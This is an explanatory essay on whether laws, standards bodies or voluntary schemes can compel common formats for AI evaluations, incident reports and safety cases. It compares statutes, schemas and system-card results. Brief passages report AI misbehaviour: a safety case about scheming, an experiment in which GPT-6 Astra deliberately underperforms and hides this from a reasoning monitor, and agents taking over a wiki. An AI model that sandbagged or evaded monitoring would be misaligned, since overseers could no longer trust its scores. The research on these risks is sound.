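# Who can compel common formats for AI evaluations, incident reports and safety cases

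## Three kinds of safety evidence and what a common format would cover

Evidence about the safety of an advanced AI model mostly comes in three kinds of document. Evaluation results record how the model did on tests. Incident reports record harm or near misses once people are using the model. Safety cases are arguments that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Companies, outside testers and governments each write these documents differently. Anyone who wants to compare two models, or count how often a failure happens, first has to work out whether different authors meant the same thing by the same word.

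A common format would do part of that work. It is an agreed set of fields, definitions and encoding that lets people read reports from different authors side by side. Several bodies have drafted one for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main frameworks and finds that they differ on what an incident is, how to classify it and what to record. It is still an open question who could make everyone use the same format.

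### The documents and their readers

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, though the word has no fixed use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, applies it to a set of tasks presented to a model. The guide notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise. In an invented example, a company called Larkfield gives its model, Larkfield-2, 200 problems about breaking into computer networks, allows one attempt at each, and reports that the model solved 62% of them but none of the 20 hardest. Developers publish such figures in model reports (often called "system cards" or "model cards"), which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outside evaluators and government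 institutes also run tests. Readers of the results include businesses deciding whether to adopt the model and officials deciding how dangerous it is.

An incident report is a notice that an AI system caused harm, or did something that meets a defined trigger. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a proposal for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard. Other writers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have become an incident but did not. In the invented case, a hospital books its operating theatres through a software agent that runs on Larkfield-2. The agent double-books the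 theatres for two days, and the hospital has to postpone 140 operations. Larkfield, the hospital or a patient might report this. The reader might be a regulator, another developer whose product has the same weakness, or the editors of a public incident database, who now often work from press coverage.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Larkfield's safety case might claim that Larkfield-2, offered as a monitored online service to account holders, does not unacceptably raise the risk of a major cyberattack,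 because it cannot complete a difficult intrusion without expert help. The evidence would be the model's failure on the 20 hardest problems and a report from hired attackers. The case would lapse once further training used more than a tenth of the original computing power. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a company board or a regulator decides.

Reviewing a safety case is slow. Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer never intended. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose a meaning themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.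 They also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included the tools and memory around it.

### Five layers of a format

American hospitals faced the same problem earlier. *Common Formats for Patient Safety Data Collection and Event Reporting* (2009), a notice from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), used one name for descriptions of the events to report, the data elements to collect about each, and technical specifications for sending the data electronically. According to HHS, the agency's parent department, the formats covered near misses and unsafe conditions as well as events that reached a patient. People who call for a "common format" in AI may want all of these parts or only some, so it helps to consider them separately.

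Drafters usually begin with the data elements, which are defined fields such as the date of detection or the type of harm. Perset and colleagues started from 88 candidates and kept 29. They argued that countries should align before they set up reporting schemes because aligning afterwards would cost more. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: title, description, the AI system's link to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and harm type. A report can therefore satisfy the framework without giving a date or naming the system. In finance, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has 87 items. Authorities that adopt it may leave out 39, so all adopters are certain to share only 48.

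The vocabulary determines what the entries mean. The European Commission's template for AI incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a detection date but does not formally define them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could therefore be the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. The Commission asks about users who were harmed, while the OECD's list of those affected includes children, trade unions and businesses. Sidhu and colleagues would keep some differences, since two classifications can usefully coexist if one sorts incidents by cause and the other by harm. Conflicting definitions are worse because legal obligations depend on them.

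A schema is a machine-readable specification of which data elements a record holds and how to encode them, meaning how a computer should store them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists three versions of FIRE, all with the same items: a spreadsheet for training staff, a data model, and an example in XBRL, a machine-readable language for business reporting. An AI incident database can have a detailed vocabulary without a formal encoding. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database has a schema in JSON, a common text format for data, while the harm categories in the better-known AI Incident Database are fine-grained but not formal.

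The trigger is the rule for when a report is required. FIRE leaves triggers and deadlines to each authority. AI laws already have different triggers. The EU's AI Act requires a report only after actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some deception by a model before any harm occurs.

The remaining part is the measurement protocol, which sets the prompts and tools for a test, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The equivalent in an incident report is the method for rating severity or finding the cause. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no standard method for either.

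Suppose Larkfield and the hospital both report the double-booking, which began on 2 March, and both fill in the same five fields.

| Layer | Larkfield's report | The hospital's report |
|---|---|---|
| Data elements | Start, detection and end dates; people affected; result of replaying the task | The same five |
| Vocabulary | Ended 6 March, when the company shipped a repair; 3 people affected, the clerks who used the agent | Ended 27 March, when the last postponed patient had surgery; 140 people affected, the patients |
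| Encoding | A letter in PDF | A JSON file |
| Trigger | Injury to a patient who got worse while waiting, confirmed on 20 March | A near miss, noticed on 4 March |
| Measurement protocol | One replay, without access to the booking software; the error did not recur | Twenty replays with access; the error recurred in 3 |

In a spreadsheet, the two reports would fill the same columns, but they would give the incident's duration as 4 days and 25 days, and the number of people affected as 3 and 140. A converter, meaning software that translates records from one format into another, could turn Larkfield's letter into JSON, but it could not derive a count of patients from a count of clerks or supply the nineteen replays that Larkfield never ran. The two channels also have different triggers. If every patient had stayed well, Larkfield would have filed nothing, and anyone comparing totals from the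 two channels would mistake a difference in reporting rules for a difference in safety.

For evaluations, the protocol matters most because scores can vary considerably with how a tester runs the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes draft guidance from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, that treats running a test and reporting its results as separate stages. Two testers could follow the same reporting rules and still run different tests. It also isn't obvious that both should have to follow the same protocol. The International Network advises testers to score answers the same way every time but to let prompts vary when testing the most a model can do, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model's abilities.

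Safety cases are further from a common format. The DeepMind reviewers had trouble with vocabulary, but even the outline of a safety case is still unsettled. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that the field lacks a coherent structure that practitioners can reuse across model types and regulatory regimes.

### Five powers behind the word "compel"

Anyone who can compel a common format might hold any of five powers: to demand a report, set its content, set its form, check it, and punish noncompliance. Content is what the report must cover, such as how many people an incident hurt, and form is the fields, definitions and encoding it uses. A law can require a company to report the number of people injured but leave it free to choose its own counting method and send the answer in a letter. A format mandate is a binding rule about form, on top of the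 duty to report. A rule about the measurement protocol would go further, because it would govern how the test is run as well as how it is reported.

An organisation gains none of these powers by writing a good form. The Financial Stability Board specified FIRE down to the permitted values, but its decisions are not binding and it does not collect incident reports. Each national authority chooses whether to adopt all of the format, part of it or none.

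The power to demand safety information is weak if the rules are vague about what must be disclosed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how vehicle manufacturers responded when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered questions in confusing language, and one later recalled vehicles for a fault it had said was not a safety matter. Similarly, some state data breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose thefts in which the encryption key was also taken. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap, though complaints are an indirect measure of safety. The evasion is clear, however, and a better file format would not have prevented it.

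Checking safety evidence requires access and staff. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes both mandatory incident formats and an independent investigative agency that could uncover facts unknown when a report was filed. Such an agency does not need the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim think this is partly why companies cooperate with it.

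Governments can formally have some of these powers but make little use of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries separately on whether they have an official reporting channel, whether any rule requires companies to use it, and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents.

### Reporting and sharing

Companies also share safety information with one another voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes this from incident reporting. Incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, after a particular event and usually because a law requires them. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments, and often concerns dangers that have not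 yet caused an incident. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since piloted exchanges about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

The distinction matters most for near misses. Wei and Heim cite one hospital estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so the channel used for them determines where most of the evidence ends up. The Frontier Model Forum would send them mainly through sharing, arguing that firms disclose less when disclosure can bring a penalty or trigger a reporting duty. The Forum represents the firms that would bear that duty, but aviation gives its argument some independent support. American aviation staff send safety reports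 to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Protection from punishment may be necessary for candid reporting, but the railway record suggests it is not enough.

It also affects who chooses the format. A legislature can set the format of a report it demands, whereas a sharing scheme uses one its members will accept.

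### Four positions on who should settle the format

People who want the law to set the format argue that only a legislature or regulator can bind a company that would rather not be compared with others. CSET takes this position on incident reports and recommends publishing mandatory reporting formats.

Others would hand the drafting to standards bodies, where engineers, companies and officials can work out the technical detail under open procedures. The resulting consensus standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it.

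Supporters of voluntary convergence expect developers and their customers to settle on a shared format because it saves work, and trust them to know which details are useful. They fear that a mandate would add paperwork and discourage candour.

The last group thinks it is too early to fix any format, because doing so could lock in poor tests and categories that soon go out of date. NIST gives them some support on evaluations, judging in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

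## How incompatible reports hinder comparison of model risk

All four camps accept that safety reports differ, but they disagree about how much a common format would help. Evaluation results offer the best evidence, because researchers have gathered more than 200,000 of them in one database and can count what is missing.

In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It took a blog post to explain the difference. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the evaluation harness, the software that runs a model through a test and records the scores. Testers got 63.7 with a harness called HELM and 48.8 with one called lm-eval-harness.

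### One loss, two perplexities

Sometimes two testers get the same raw result and differ only in the arithmetic they do afterwards. Perplexity, a common score for language models, is an example. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adds these up over the whole text. Call the total loss L. The tester then divides L by the length of the text and raises e to the result. But "length" can mean the number of tokens, T, or the number of words, W:

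perplexity per token = exp(L / T)

perplexity per word = exp(L / W)

Batzner and colleagues give both figures for Llama-2-7B, another Meta model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. A script that divides by tokens yields 5.47, and a tool that divides by words yields 8.79. They state that L is identical in both cases, so the whole gap must come from the denominator. Taking logarithms gives L / T = 1.70 and L / W = 2.17, which means that the text has about 1.28 tokens per word. A 1,000-word passage would have about 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174, or 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word. The exponential turns this difference into 5.47 against 8.79.

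No fixed ratio converts per-token perplexity to per-word perplexity, because different models split text differently. OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. The choice of unit also changes how far apart the models look, since OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word.

Engineers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged it. If they measured 8.79 for the compressed version and looked up 5.47 for the original, they would conclude that compression had badly damaged a model that might be fine.

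### What the public record leaves out

Every Eval Ever is a paper, a schema and a public database built on that schema. Each record has five blocks. The source block records who ran the test and whether the result came from a fresh run or from a paper or leaderboard. Another block identifies the model and how the tester accessed it. The configuration block holds settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The results block gives each score, its range and whether higher is better, since 0.31 is good on some toxicity measures but poor on a coding test. An optional last block holds the individual questions and answers.

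By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and the results had arrived in 31 formats. Converters automate much of the translation, but many fields stay empty. The inference platform, the service through which the tester reached the model, is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of rows. A few very large sources strongly affect that figure. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, the platform was recorded in 27% of rows on average.

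Both numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the schema has a separate field for software on a tester's own computers, and testers who fill that in have good reason to leave the platform blank. Testers have less excuse for leaving out the temperature and maximum answer length, which any of them could report. Under the equal weighting, those are present only 23% of the time.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis in *Evaluation Cards*. They use results from the same database, and the two projects share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff to work out what should accompany a published score. Their software joins the test results to descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and reconciles different names for the same model. It also checks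 whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different reporters agree. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

For an ordinary test, the check on whether a result can be rerun requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length, yet 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one required field. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers filled in none. Some developers may have put the settings in a footnote that no converter picked up, so I would not read the zero as proof of secrecy.

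For software agents, which take actions with tools, the check also requires the test plan and its limits, and no agent result included them. This omission is serious because the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can reverse a ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, one of the agent benchmarks in the database, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and 51.1%, respectively. The newer model therefore looks much better with Claude Code but somewhat worse with CORE-Agent, and a table of scores could easily omit which scaffold was used.

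Most results also cannot be checked against another party's score, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have a score from only one party. Where several parties did report, the rate of disagreement depends on how one counts. Scores from different parties diverged by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which different organisations reported the same metric. Those 181 groups are not a random sample, and the threshold does not account for chance variation between runs. The 51.9% figure is a reason to expect disagreement when a second organisation runs a test, but it is a poor estimate for the pairs with only one reporter.

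Besides the settings, readers need to know the circumstances of testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined how 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 described them. Only seven specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. Three covered how the evaluators got the job, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and those passages were mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline. None gave conditions that would make its findings out of date, such as the limit on further training in Larkfield's safety case. Reporting also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

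Some newer reports better describe the access that outside evaluators had. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside evaluator METR says that it had ten business days with the model, could see its reasoning, and also used a source of information it cannot disclose. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says that testing time was short and that it could not complete its agent-based tests of whether people can monitor the model.

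National institutes can avoid some of these differences by testing several companies' models themselves. The British and American institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in November and December 2024. Staufer and colleagues gave the two reports identical marks on all nine parts of their checklist, with full marks for scope and limitations, half marks for method and access, and zero for selection and payment of evaluators. This suggests that the institutes wrote up their work in a consistent way. But the marks are for thoroughness of reporting, so they don't establish that the institutes ran the same tests in the same way for both reports.

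### What happened when researchers reran old tests

To check how much a full record helps, Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three small models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared the scores question by question with HELM's official ones. This is close to the best case for repeating a test, because anyone can download the models and HELM publishes how it runs its tests.

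Three of the 42 comparisons failed, all on a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but none of the questions were the same. A change in a data-handling library had altered the order of the rows, so the same procedure with the same random seed picked different products. Anyone who matched answers by question number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions. The researchers caught the problem because their converter computes a fingerprint from the text of each question and its reference answer.

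On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's official scores were zero, while its new ones were low but above zero. The official answers were blank because each had begun with a line break, which the recipe treats as a signal to stop, so the software had removed all the text before scoring. The official run had gone through a hosting company, while the rerun used a local copy of the model. The shared format showed the blank answers, but the researchers had to search HELM's own files and code to find out about the hosting company.

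On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed for all three models. Chance alone could explain the disagreements, because the recipe calls for random sampling. If a model succeeds on a question with probability p, two independent runs will both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 92% when p is 4%. Smaller differences remained on other tests, mostly in Pythia's answers, and the records were not detailed enough to show whether numerical precision, the software or something else caused them.

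### Two reports on biological risk

Readers can learn little about danger from those benchmarks, so they depend mostly on model reports. Developers divide the subject differently in these reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities, the last of which covers biology, hacking and manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four risk domains, including machine learning research, and treats misalignment separately. The amount of evidence also varies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July 2025 comparison, found that Anthropic had reported ten or more biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and that DeepSeek had reported none for R1.

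Results from OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to be comparable. The companies published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 two days apart in September 2026, and both used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test's questions are about laboratory problems, and some include an image. In OpenAI's version, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

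| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes | 58% |
| Bar the developer set | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts | 22.1%, the experts' average |
| Handling of refusals | Reports both figures | Took several biology scores from an earlier version trained without safeguards |
| Rating | High | Treated as CB-1 |

A reader can safely conclude that both models beat the average expert on this test by a wide margin, but not which model did better. Mythos is ahead if OpenAI's raw figure is used and behind if the adjusted one is. OpenAI's test has 322 questions, so a score near 56% has a margin of error of about five points either way from chance alone, which is more than the gap between 55.78% and 58%. Anthropic had also recently updated its own version of the test, and the update reversed the order of two earlier models.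 Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version and trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, so a gap of similar size between companies would not mean much either.

How a developer scores refusals can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI ran a separate test of 60 questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. Counting refusals and evasive answers as successes added 16 and raised the score to 90%. OpenAI presents the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards but less useful for working out how many of those 16 questions the model could have answered.

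The ratings are similar but not equivalent. OpenAI's High level means meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. Anthropic's CB-1 means significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining and deploying weapons with catastrophic potential. Both companies apply the rating as a precaution, and both concluded that their model fell short of the next level. A reader can therefore roughly compare the companies' decisions, but the two cards don't support a claim that one model adds more biological risk than the other.

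### The same problem in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates Astra Critical, its top level, because the model can find unknown flaws and devise new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers, because it had not yet seen the model develop novel offensive methods. At Google DeepMind, a "Critical Capability Level" is any level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 update. A headline that a model had "reached a critical level" would therefore mean different things at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

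The two companies' scores are hard to compare, although both used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI reported 100%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, explains that this figure pools what the model achieved over five attempts at each flaw. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that the model may have encountered some of the flaws before. Anthropic instead reported an average, with Mythos capturing 11.80 of 16 possible markers of progress per attempt. The average rose to 12.61 when the software prompted the model to continue after it stopped early. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same performance. A model that fully succeeds once in five attempts at every flaw would score 100% when pooled, even if it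 achieved nothing in the other four.

Results on ExploitGym, a larger test, are also hard to compare. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. Anthropic instead counts successful attacks under two-hour and six-hour limits, and uses the model under test to judge whether each attack exploited the intended flaw. Dividing Anthropic's count by the 869 tasks would give a percentage, but it would be comparable with OpenAI's only if the time limits, defences and judging also matched.

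Comparisons between models are more reliable within one company's report. Anthropic gave three of its models 250 attempts each at attacking a version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, Mythos 5 produced 221 and Opus 5 produced 131. Comparisons with the same company's older reports are less reliable. OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores from its tests with challenging prompts to those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

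An outside assessment helps only if it uses terms the same way as the developer's own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a firm that tests models' hacking ability, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" in its tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, but both could be right if a "well-protected" system has weaker defences than a "fully hardened" one.

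### Is the problem format or measurement?

A shared schema would help with only some of these discrepancies. The rest come from differences in how people run tests, and for those a schema would merely produce tidier records of incomparable numbers.

| Discrepancy | Effect of a shared schema | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 | Removes it | With the total loss and both lengths on record, anyone can compute either figure |
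| ExploitBench scores pooled or averaged | Removes it | Results for each attempt allow both calculations |
| Refusals counted as successes or failures | Removes it | Readers can apply one rule to both models if each refusal is marked |
| LLaMA 65B at 63.7 or 48.8 | Exposes it | The record names the harness, but someone has to rerun the test |
| Pythia's blank answers | Exposes it | The blanks are visible, though their cause is not |
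| Different scaffolds or time limits | Exposes it | Nobody can calculate what a model would have done with four more hours |
| A score from only one party | Leaves it | A second party has to run the test |
| Critical at OpenAI, Tier 1 at Anthropic | Leaves it | The companies have to agree on what the levels mean |
| Earlier exposure to the test, or deliberate underperformance | Leaves it | The recorded score is accurate but misleading |

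A schema would remove important discrepancies, including differences in how testers pool attempts and count refusals. These are choices about how to add up results that the tester already has, rather than differences in protocol. If the format includes every attempt, readers can recalculate the scores in the same way for each report. A format with room only for a headline score would fix almost none of these discrepancies, so the amount of detail matters more than whether everyone uses the same file type.

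Exposing a discrepancy also has some value, since people can't agree on a time limit until they know that their limits differ. Batzner and colleagues' project keeps both of two valid runs and shows how they differ, but they say it does not decide which is correct. That may be enough for a researcher, but an official who has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release still needs somebody to choose a protocol.

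Deliberate underperformance is the clearest example of a problem that a common format cannot fix. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The experiment shows that the model can underperform when told to, but is not evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, a report of the lower score would understate what the model knows, even if it followed the format exactly.

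Shared reporting is unlikely to produce a ranking of models by risk from dangerous capabilities. Agreed definitions might help more with incident reports, since frameworks differ even on what counts as an incident. Safety cases may be harder to compare than either evaluations or incident reports. For evaluations, the most useful step would be to record each question and attempt, but developers have reasons not to publish those records. OpenAI keeps its 60 questions on practical know-how unpublished, which helps keep them out of training data. Detailed records of a weapons evaluation could also help people who want to build weapons. A developer could show such records to a regulator in confidence, but the current schemas are voluntary, and the only consequence of leaving a field blank is a visible gap.

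## The case for formats prescribed by law

A law can penalize companies for leaving a field blank and can set a deadline. It also binds companies that would never have agreed to a voluntary schema.

The EU's AI Act shows that a law can bind companies that reject a voluntary code on the same subject. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice explains how to do this, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Meta declined in 2025, so it avoided the code's detailed commitments but is still subject to the duty in the Act.

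The threat of a fine may also lead companies to report in doubtful cases. In September 2026 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the event did not obviously meet the Act's definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account described a breach of fundamental rights law or serious damage to property. But the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover, and the code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing was probably the safer choice. This is only one case, and OpenAI had another reason to report, since it had just said it needed to disclose more.

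The possible fines vary widely. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, a fine of 3% is €300 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, has the same $1 million limit but counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that filed a report 30 days late could be fined $30 million.

A regulator can also ask follow-up questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response. The editors of a public incident database could ask the same questions, but the companies could ignore them. The request is slightly awkward for defenders of the present rules, though, because one would expect a reporting system to have already collected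 basic facts such as the number of incidents and the places affected.

### What the laws require

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Article 55 covers the general-purpose models that many such systems are built on, and the code of practice sets out the details. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace both with a federal system. It would also displace Illinois's SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups with them as a closely related state law on frontier safety.

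| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Prescribed fields | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office | None in the article; a draft template has five sections | Each country decides; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises |
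| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The same kinds of harm, involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code lists dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and cause, among others | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation |
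| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in California, but theft of weights or loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | Date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, anything a regulation adds | $1 million per violation per day |

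"Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. "Catastrophic" harm, in both the Californian law and the federal bill, means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The laws specify deadlines much more precisely than the form of a report. They set separate deadlines of 2 and 10 days, or 24 and 72 hours. But the American laws require only three or four items in the report itself, and a company could meet California's requirements in a one-page letter.

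### Europe's dormant duty and its draft form

The EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, but apparently not Article 73. An amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, moved the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The legal text published by the Council of the EU (2026) delays three sections of one chapter of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Its start date therefore still seems to be 2 August 2026, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

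In practice, the duty probably binds almost nobody yet. One of the postponed sections contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells recruitment software today could reasonably argue that it has no Article 73 reports to file before December 2027.

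The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft with a reporting template on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one.

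The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, goes well beyond the article. It has a fixed format for dates, five types of report (from "initial" to "final, non-reportable") and eight boxes for the kind of harm. It also has a field for whether the company has already reported the incident under another law, so the drafters evidently expect duplicate filings. A regulator could use these fields to count deaths or measure the average delay between an incident and its detection.

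The template is weaker on everything that explains an incident. What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause all go into one text box. Other fields are for a serial number, a lot number and the "manufacturer awareness date", which suggests that someone adapted the template from a form for physical products. The "model" field sits beside the catalogue number and seems to mean a product model. If a hospital's booking agent failed while running on Larkfield-2, the invented model from earlier, one company might enter "Larkfield-2" there and another the name of the agent. A regulator who searched the reports for faults in Larkfield-2 would then miss some of the relevant reports.

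Who receives a report can also depend on whether the same company built the system and its underlying model. The amended Act puts the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the booking agent counted as high-risk and Larkfield had built it, Larkfield would report to the AI Office. If a different company had built the agent on Larkfield-2, that company would report to the authority in each country where the incident happened. The AI Office must pass the reports it receives to the relevant national authority, but a shared archive would still need reports sent by either route to use the same fields.

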